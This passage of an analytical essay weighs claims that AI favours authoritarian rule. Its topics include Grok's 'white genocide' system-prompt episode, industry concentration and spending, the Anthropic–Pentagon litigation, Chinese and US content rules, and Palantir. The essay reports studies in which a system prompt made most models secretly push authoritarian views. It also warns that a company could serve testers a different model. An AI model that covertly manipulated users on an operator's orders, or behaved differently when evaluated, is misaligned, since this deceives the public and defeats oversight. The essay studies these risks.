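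Refusals like these are closer to Glasius's definition of an authoritarian practice than a high questionnaire score is, because they deprive people of information in an organised way. Questionnaires can miss such refusals completely. DeepSeek had one of the lowest rates in AuAu when it answered in its own words (17%), but the version Pan and Xu tested refused more than a third of their questions.

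### Who changed Grok?

Developers outside China also adjust their models in ways that have political effects. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after users publicised pictures that were historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive. The clearest case of a change to a system prompt involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which answers users publicly on his social network X.

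On 14 May 2025 Grok began making claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, including in unrelated conversations. Two days later xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, the company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

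Outsiders can check only part of this explanation. The behaviour began suddenly and on one subject, which fits a changed prompt. But xAI investigated itself, and according to Neowin (2025) it did not disclose who had made the change or bypassed the existing review, so the public cannot tell whether that person was acting on instructions. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders check, if Grok actually runs on the published text. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

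Even if xAI's account is true, it is worrying, because it means one person could change what a widely used chatbot told the public about a political subject. People noticed quickly because the change was clumsy. A prompt that made Grok slightly more favourable to one party, and only when users asked about that party, could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Einwiller and colleagues tested a prompt that told the models to secretly promote authoritarian views. It made 15 of the 17 models agree more with authoritarian statements, or 12 of 14 if the Olmo versions are counted as one model. The same models gave many more authoritarian answers to realistic requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to follow the prompt, so a developer can evidently train a model to resist. YandexGPT 5 hardly changed. The researchers do not know why, but it may just be bad at following system prompts.

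These results give more reason to worry about operators than to think that models are authoritarian by nature. Without the prompt, the same models rarely gave authoritarian answers to realistic requests, and a prompt telling them to defend civil liberties would presumably work too. The results do not refute Geuter or McQuillan, who base their case on how companies build AI and how institutions use it, not on the opinions in its answers. They lend some support to the tilt claim, because the owner of a popular chatbot can reach far more people with a system prompt than an opposition group can with its own.

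Regular testing would make such changes harder to hide. Researchers could put the same political questions to a chatbot every day, in several languages, and look for sudden shifts. They would probably have caught the change to Grok within hours, but they could miss a slant that was there from the start. Einwiller and colleagues also warn that a company could recognise the testers and give them a different model from the one the public uses, though they have seen no sign of this.

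## Why do so few companies build the largest models, and does that matter politically?

Very few companies own a chatbot that millions of people use. Alex Hanna (2024), a sociologist and co-author of the book *The AI Con*, attributes this to the technology itself. In *The AI/Fascism Nexus*, written days after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, she calls the accumulation of "economic power, data, and compute into the hands of the few" a central requirement of generative AI, and asks how a technology that requires this could be anything but authoritarian.

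The argument that concentrated ownership of large models favours authoritarian rule rests on six claims: larger models are better, building them costs tens of billions of dollars, only a few companies can pay, everyone else comes to depend on those companies, this dependence gives them political power, and they use that power for authoritarian ends. The conclusion needs all six. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 26% chance (0.8⁶). Researchers can settle much of the economic part using company accounts and chip sales, but there is far less evidence for the political part.

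### What does a leading model cost?

Over the past decade, developers have found that models trained with more compute usually perform better. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, treats this as the main lesson of the period. *Artificial Power* (2025), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes "bigger-is-better" as a paradigm that suits the companies that already own the chips. That may explain why those companies like the approach, but it doesn't explain why rivals with few chips haven't found a better one. Chinese developers have every reason to look for one, yet Epoch AI considers their shortage of compute a huge handicap.

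A single training run costs less than the argument assumes. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, estimates that the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Developers spend much more on working out what to train. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final training of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

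A developer also needs compute to serve its users, and OpenAI has about a billion of them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the typical cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. "Tens of billions" is therefore about right for a company that wants to lead the field and serve a billion people, but far too high for one capable model.

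The companies that own most of the data centres spend even more. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. These figures overstate their spending on AI because they include ordinary cloud services and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

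### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, and updated them on 2 November. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue from July to September was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blames compute it rented at short notice. Its expenses also included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity, without which it would have made an operating profit.

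AI Now claimed that no profitable use of the technology existed or was in sight, but these figures show that this is out of date. They also show how much spending a company has to promise to remain a leading developer. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, or 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, mostly on compute and infrastructure. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the same rate, so the company needs to keep growing or keep attracting investors.

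Some of the $895 billion in commitments is more binding than the rest. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Another $213.8 billion depends on other companies' financing, facilities or approvals, or comes with a right to terminate, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic may never have to pay some of that $213.8 billion.

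Anthropic's history is mixed evidence for the claim that only a few companies can pay to build the largest models. Its spending on compute grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so a young company could still become a leading developer. But it did so with large investments from Amazon and Google, two of its competitors.

### Which parts of the industry are concentrated?

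Chipmaking is the most concentrated part of the AI supply chain. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the leading AI chips, and a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of them except Huawei's. Nvidia in turn depends on its four or five largest customers for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. Regulators have sometimes kept the chip industry from becoming more concentrated. AI Now cites Nvidia's failed attempt to buy the chip designer Arm, which then did well on its own.

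Five American companies own most of the data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and computers they rent abroad.

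Frontier training, which means building the most capable models of the day, has at least five serious competitors. Epoch AI estimates how much compute each was using in December 2025, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chips:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% |
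| Meta | 996,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% |

Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. The shares in the table give about 2,200, and under the 2023 US merger guidelines a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. But five equal companies would score 2,000, only slightly less, so no single company dominates. The true figure is lower because the table leaves out every smaller developer. The estimates for Google and Meta are also very rough. All five companies are American, as is every model that Epoch AI has ranked at the frontier since 2023.

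Applications are the least concentrated part of the AI industry, since anyone can rent or download a model and build a product for dentists or tax advisers. General chatbots are an exception, because a handful of them reach most users. These chatbots matter most to anyone worried about what the public reads.

### Who depends on whom?

Developers depend heavily on the owners of data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs first and learn about its business from its orders. All three also invest in Anthropic, compete with it and buy from it, as *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) explains. Anthropic also rents chips from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which makes the rival chatbot Grok, in deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. From early 2027,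 either side can end those deals with 90 days' notice.

AI Now sees the same dependence in how products reach the public. When the US government asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI and the search company Perplexity both offered to buy it, because even a good product needs a way to reach users. In September 2025 the judge declined to order the sale, partly because generative AI had brought Google new competitors, whereas AI Now treats the same companies as evidence of dependence.

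The people who pay for models are much freer. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Price cuts on new models and negotiated discounts reduced the company's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. An executive at Mozilla told Axios that, for many routine tasks, a leading model can cost up to 50 times as much as a cheaper one (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

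Customers can also use open-weight models instead of closed ones. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it at six to seven months, and Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the frontier within about a year. The cost of a given capability therefore falls quickly, even as it becomes more expensive to be the first to reach a new one.

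A lead of a few months matters more for some purposes than others. A hacker with the best model may find a weakness before the defenders do. Sorting intercepted messages or leaked documents doesn't require this month's best model, so having it gives neither a police force nor a newspaper much advantage in that work. But the open-weight models a newspaper could use instead have a political drawback. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the leading ones of the past year all came from China, where developers work under the censorship rules that Pan and Xu studied.

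In *Technofascism and the AI Stage of Late Capitalism* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the political theorist Benoit Dillet quotes the economist Cédric Durand, who argues that large technology companies set out to make individuals, businesses and institutions dependent on them, because their services are often infrastructure that society can't do without. This is truer of cloud computing than of language models. A tax office can often switch models easily, since they take ordinary text, but moving all its records and software to a different cloud may take years.

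### Does generative AI require concentration?

Hanna's "requirement" can be tested as Winner's essay suggests, by asking whether anyone can do without it. The examples of two Chinese developers partly answer this. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion, and both Chinese companies released capable models. Dillet thinks DeepSeek's R1 model of early 2025 similarly showed that the industry's huge investments were not really needed.

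That conclusion holds only if the cheap models could exist without the expensive ones. A company that follows the leaders can read what they publish, skip the experiments that failed, and train on text written by a leading model, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. If cheap models generally depend on such copying, somebody still has to pay to develop the leading models, and Hanna is partly right.

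A follower that skips failed experiments should spend a larger share of its research compute on final training. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in the companies' accounts. MiniMax spent 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%, but Z.ai's 12.3% was not clearly different from OpenAI's share. The comparison covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, so it doesn't settle whether followers skip failed experiments.

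Even $141 million is more than most cooperatives or newspapers could raise, so a capable model seems to need a large organisation or a generous funder, but that doesn't mean only a few can own one. For the most advanced models, Hanna's claim is close to true by definition, because only a few can ever be ahead of the rest.

Concentrated production is also weak evidence of a political effect by itself. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners, and nobody thinks that flying requires an authoritarian state. Hanna makes a subtler argument, taken from Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the first chatbot. He wrote in 1976 that computers had rescued American institutions that would otherwise have had to change after the Second World War. Such a technology would favour whoever was already in charge, which is a version of the tilt claim, but it would also preserve courts and elections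 where they already existed.

### How do the companies turn wealth into political power?

Political spending is the most visible route. Musk gave an exceptional $288 million to committees supporting Trump in 2024, while Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director and early backer of OpenAI, gave millions to support Kamala Harris. Hanna describes how groups led by the investors Garry Tan and Michael Moritz put millions into pro-business candidates and measures in local politics around San Francisco. She also notes that cryptocurrency companies helped to unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. The same industry paid for advertisements supporting Democrats in other states.

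AI companies and their investors have since adopted the crypto industry's methods. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The fund supports candidates of both parties who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who want stricter rules.

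Lobbying costs even less. Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying the federal government in 2024, and OpenAI spent less than $2 million. Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 is more than 5,000 times its 2024 lobbying bill. This is a problem for the argument, because drug companies, crypto exchanges or a single rich person can also afford political influence without a frontier model, and breaking up the largest AI developers would not change that.

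Concentration may still make political action easier. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that a small group with a lot at stake organises more readily than a large group whose members each have little to gain. Five developers can agree on a position more easily than 100 million chatbot users can. But Leading the Future and Public First Action have opposite goals, so the companies have not formed a single bloc, at least on regulation.

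AI Now is more worried about power that comes from the building boom. It says companies use competition with China to win public support for data centres, including tax exemptions worth billions of dollars. It also argues that the big technology companies will profit from the boom even if AI disappoints. Anthropic's spending commitments lend some support to this worry. If the company could not pay, its three main cloud suppliers would lose a lot of expected income, and politicians might feel obliged to intervene to protect jobs and investors.

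The same commitments leave the companies exposed to governments, which can withhold the electricity, building permits and imported chips they need. AI Now itself calls the industry's power inflated and open to disruption, and points to the antitrust cases in which judges ruled that Google had illegal monopolies in search and advertising. Google lost those cases despite its wealth, although it kept its Chrome browser.

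### Do the founders' beliefs matter?

Political power need not serve authoritarian ends, so the argument also requires a motive. The journalist Gil Durán offers one in his bestseller *The Nerd Reich: Silicon Valley Fascism and the War on Democracy* (2026). In an interview (Hendrix 2026, *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'*), he describes the book's subject as "a cult of apocalyptic billionaires" who think they are destined to end democracy and countries such as the United States. He says that crypto and AI are their weapons, and that he tells much of the story in their own words, taken from their manifestos and long podcast appearances.

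Quoting these men is a sound way to show what they believe, but it doesn't show how many others agree. Mokre considers such believers marginal in the industry. Their beliefs also pose different threats. Durán has written about the "network state", the idea that online communities could acquire land and found their own countries, and about Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras. Wanting to leave a democracy in this way is a different problem from wanting to rule one, although a rich person might try to do both.

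A further objection is that an owner's beliefs do not determine what his product does. Henry Ford published antisemitic articles in his newspaper, the *Dearborn Independent*, through much of the 1920s, but his cars did not spread those views. The objection is weaker for language models than for most products, because a chatbot that answers questions about politics can spread views as a newspaper does. Grok's lean towards advocates of national sovereignty fits Musk's politics, for example, but Buyl and colleagues could not tell whether he or the training data was responsible.

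When the same model is used to check invoices, its owner's beliefs matter mainly through what he does with the profits, as Henry Ford's did when car sales supported his loss-making newspaper.

If founders' beliefs do not determine what their products do, that is equally true of founders who profess democratic values. We can learn no more about what Claude does for a police force from the warnings about autocrats by Anthropic's chief executive than we can learn about Grok from Musk's posts. Contracts and tests of the models are better evidence. If two companies whose founders disagree politically sell the same surveillance tool to the same agency, it is probably because the agency wants the tool and will pay for it.

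### Oligarchy, corporate capture and state control

Writers on technofascism often fail to distinguish three dangers, which differ in who is in control. In an oligarchy, a few rich people govern, whether or not they hold office. In corporate capture, officials who should supervise an industry serve it instead. Under state control, a government makes companies do what it wants.

Capture is probably the best documented of these in AI, but much of it isn't authoritarian. If a company wins a tax exemption for a data centre, the public loses money, but no one is prevented from speaking out. Capture would fit Glasius's definition better if companies obtained a law that kept benefit-scoring models secret from claimants. Researchers could examine how politicians who took AI money voted. If they voted only for lighter regulation, the last step of the argument would have little support. Votes for wider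 surveillance or limits on protest would be much more worrying, unless those politicians already held such views.

Dillet describes Musk's period at DOGE as a merger between large technology companies and the federal government, and thinks its aim was to capture the state. For a few months Musk did have power that no voter had given him. But he fell out with Trump in June 2025, and Trump threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts. An oligarch who can lose so much by quarrelling with the president is not really in charge. Hanna had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably embrace Trump as Musk had, but by early 2026 Anthropic was in open conflict with the administration over military uses of Claude.

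China is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that concentrated ownership makes AI authoritarian. Its companies have about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, and its six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Several of them compete fiercely and give their models away. Yet they all have to follow the same censorship rules, which more competition would not change.

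When only a few companies build the largest models, state control can become easier or harder. A government that wants to influence what chatbots tell the public has fewer companies to deal with. But a company with $147 billion in cash and credit, as Anthropic had in September 2026, can afford years of litigation against a government, unlike a start-up that depends on one public contract.

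## Who decides when a government wants a model for surveillance or coercion?

Anthropic has been fighting the US government in court since March 2026, after it refused to let the Department of Defense use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. Both restrictions were in a contract. A contract is one of several ways to stop a government from using a model, and somebody can override each of them.

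| What can stop a use | How it works | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature forbids the use | Later legislators, or officials who read the law narrowly or ignore it |
| Contract | The supplier and the agency agree on limits | An agency that demands new terms or buys elsewhere |
| Usage policy | The company sets standing rules for customers | The company itself, or a customer whose use it cannot see |
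| The model's refusals | Post-training teaches the model to decline | The developer, or anyone who retrains an open-weight model |
| Staff | Employees or officials object, leak or resign | Employers, who can replace them |
| Courts | A judge rules the use unlawful | A higher court, or legislators who change the law |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows how weak two of these can be. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to get around the refusals. Anthropic supplies defence and intelligence customers with separate models, called Claude Gov, under a looser usage policy that permits offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. A developer that wants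 to serve a government can therefore remove many of a model's refusals itself.

Anthropic's usage policy depends largely on the customer's honesty. The company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, enforce the policy by technical means or switch off a model it has delivered. If officers had secretly used Claude to watch Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

### What did each side demand?

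US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks on a wider deployment, the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, required a similar clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and weapons.

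Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". US agencies can often buy data about people that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. Maréchal (2026), in *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy*, repeats a comparison between this practice and police bribing a landlord to let them search a home without a warrant. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not rule out such purchases, and LLMs make the purchased data much easier to combine and search.

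The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The argument was mainly about who should decide. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department.

The Pentagon had some practical grounds for this complaint. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. A general would not want to depend on being able to reach a supplier. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.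 Amodei told the Pentagon before it acted that the company had no objection to that use.

### How did the government respond?

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it didn't, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from defence work. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

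Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

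Within days the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies were cutting off access. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording, saying "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws, two courts

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and a different court reviews designations under each. The first law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the designation under that law in March. Tom's Hardware quotes her as rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it.

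On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of the three measures under review had been taken. He warned of hidden "backdoors", but the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised it in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

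The second law, passed in 2018, is broader. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. The majority opinion, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), read the law as covering the risk that "any person", whatever their motives, might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The test, the majority wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had pointed out that it had no remote switch. The judges answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon couldn't keep using an old one for ever.

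Every developer shapes its models through training, so this reasoning could apply to any developer, not just Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate" required deception or subversion, and that the law was never meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the government's demands or risk being designated a security threat.

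The courts also disagreed about motive. The appeals judges held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. They have a point, because Hegseth's ultimatum did not include a demand that the company stop campaigning. But Lin's account fits more of the record. If the Pentagon had only wanted a different supplier, it would have had no reason to interfere with the boot manufacturer's accounts. In his memorandum, Michael also listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown, and Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's politics when they announced the ban.

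A government that declines to buy from a company does not silence anyone, so this is not an authoritarian practice in Glasius's sense. An organised campaign to punish a company for criticising the government could well be one, and Lin found something close to that. If the appeals court is right about the motive, however, the second designation was a harsh procurement decision.

In the docket reproduced in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians all backed Anthropic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief listed for the Pentagon. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential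 supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

That argument should matter to anyone worried about unaccountable technology companies, because Americans can vote out a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. It is a good reason for the government to buy from another company, but a poor reason to try to cut Anthropic off from customers who do no military work with its products.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials of both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). On 20 November Morse thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the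 executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the second designation remains in force.

### What did the other companies agree to?

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It said the deal ruled out the two uses that Anthropic had refused, mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. But the contract language it published allowed "all lawful purposes", and restricted using its models to direct autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI announced another clause against deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

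In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just replaced his company. The contract's wording still matters, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on human control but would need OpenAI's agreement to change a fixed ban.

Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved away from Claude by September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that military users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Hegseth's January memorandum required the "any lawful use" clause in all such contracts, so Grok's maker presumably accepted it. Michael also said that relying on one company's model had been a mistake. Having several suppliers protects the military if one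 falls behind and also makes any one supplier's refusal easier to ignore.

Employees have also had trouble limiting how governments use their companies' AI. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, but Palantir later took over much of the work, and the Pentagon still uses a system called Maven. In 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, but OpenAI still worked for the Pentagon.

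### Does the refusal help or hurt the case against AI?

Both camps can use this dispute. People who blame particular companies and governments can cite it as evidence that ownership matters, because one company turned down terms that another largely accepted for a similar technology. It is also evidence against the essence claim, since nothing about LLMs made Anthropic agree. Maréchal thinks the AI industry as a whole leans towards authoritarianism, but she counts Amodei as an imperfect exception. She finds it revealing that refusing "killer robots or domestic mass surveillance" is enough to stand out in the industry.

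Critics of the technology can reply that the government punished the refusal and had nearly finished replacing Claude seven months later. The limits were also narrow, since they protected Americans from mass surveillance but not Germans or Pakistanis whose messages an American agency intercepts.

A company's refusal to supply a model is less powerful than a soldier's refusal to obey an order. One commander who disobeys may stop a coup, but a government that wants a model needs only one willing supplier. If each of five companies had an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all five would refuse would be about 33% (0.8⁵). Competition between suppliers otherwise limits the companies' power, but here it makes their refusals less effective. A law against such use would bind every supplier and the government agency seeking the model.

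### The contract tool at Veterans Affairs

Companies write usage policies mainly with dramatic harms in mind, but much of what a government does with a model looks like office work. One example is DOGE's tool for cancelling contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which a DOGE engineer, Sahil Lavingia, built quickly with cheap, general-purpose models. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, obtained the code and reported on it in June 2025.

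The tool gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. Its instructions were to consider whether the department's own staff could do the work, but they included no useful information about those staff. The model also estimated that about 1,100 contracts were worth $34 million each, when some were worth only about $35,000. In all, it marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable".

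ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used to develop better cancer treatments. Lavingia admitted there had been mistakes and said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and just follow its output. People made the final decisions, so it is unclear how many of these contracts the department would have kept without the tool.

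The cancellations were only partly a "political purge". The instruction to cancel work on diversity, equity and inclusion was political, and an elected government is entitled to change policy on these programmes. Many other cancellations had more to do with a crude idea of waste. The greater threat to accountability was that officials could cancel a hospital's contract based on the output of a model that had processed only part of the contract.

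None of the limits in the Pentagon dispute would have prevented this. A model has little reason to refuse a request to summarise a contract and assess whether it is essential, and a company that banned such requests would lose ordinary business customers. The useful safeguards would be a requirement for written reasons, time for the people affected to reply, and officials willing to say no.

### Can a government decide what a model says?

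Governments also influence models directly, through rules on their content. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services came into force in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whether the customer is a state agency or a private individual, but not to models that companies or universities use only internally.

Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the state, promotes separatism or harms the country's image. They must also prevent content that many democracies restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and register the algorithm. When a model produces illegal content, its provider must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, who can suspend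 the service.

A technical standard from 2024 turned these duties into tests. Developers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample. A second bank contains questions the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second test discourages developers from making a model avoid politics altogether and gives them a reason to teach it acceptable answers, which a user may find harder to recognise as censorship than a refusal.

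Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, applies to LLMs that federal agencies buy. Under the order, these models should be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a supplier breaks these terms and doesn't correct the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. According to the order, the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems.

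The order is less neutral than its principles. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and names no comparable belief on the right. Under a vague standard, an official might treat an accurate answer about racial discrimination as partisan. Many developers also sell nearly the same model to everyone, so if they make it more cautious to keep a federal contract, the public could get the more cautious model too.

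Despite these similarities, the two sets of rules differ greatly. An American company that loses federal business can still offer the public a model that mocks the president, and developers can challenge the American order in courts that sometimes rule against the president. A Chinese company needs official clearance before it can offer the public any chatbot, and voters cannot elect a government that promises to repeal the rules. Pan and Xu found high refusal rates in Chinese models, which China's rules probably helped to cause, but comparable evidence about the effect of the American order is lacking.

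The Anthropic dispute makes the difference less reassuring. An order limited to government purchases is fairly mild if a company can decline the contract and keep its other business, but much more coercive if officials respond by telling the company's other customers to leave. To test whether the order is influencing commercial models, researchers could compare how models from before and after it answer questions on which the order takes a side.

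### Palantir and the governments of both parties

In *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, the critical theorist Alberto Toscano (2026) treats the software company Palantir as the best case for studying what he calls technofascism. He distinguishes between its infrastructure, which joins up records from agencies such as ICE and the tax service, and its ideology that engineers should defend the supremacy of the West. Palantir advertised this ideology in April 2025 with posters on elite American campuses that said "A moment of reckoning has arrived for the West".

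Toscano thinks critics are tempted to pay too much attention to such slogans. They are also a sales pitch, he argues, and help support a stock market value far above what the company's revenue would justify. "Liberal" and "conservative" governments in America and Europe built much of the legal and technical machinery that the far right now uses. ICE, for example, bought a case-management system from Palantir in 2014, under Obama. Toscano thinks the change lies in how these parts are combined.

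This history is a good reason not to expect an election to solve the problem, because a new government inherits the databases. But it is hard to reconcile with another claim in the essay. Toscano quotes the technology scholar Jathan Sadowski, who says Palantir's purpose from the start was to provide "the data infrastructure for fascism". If Obama's officials bought the same infrastructure without being fascists, the infrastructure alone cannot make a government fascist. Toscano's point about how the parts fit together is more persuasive, but it implies that most of the danger lies in what a government does with the system and whom it targets.

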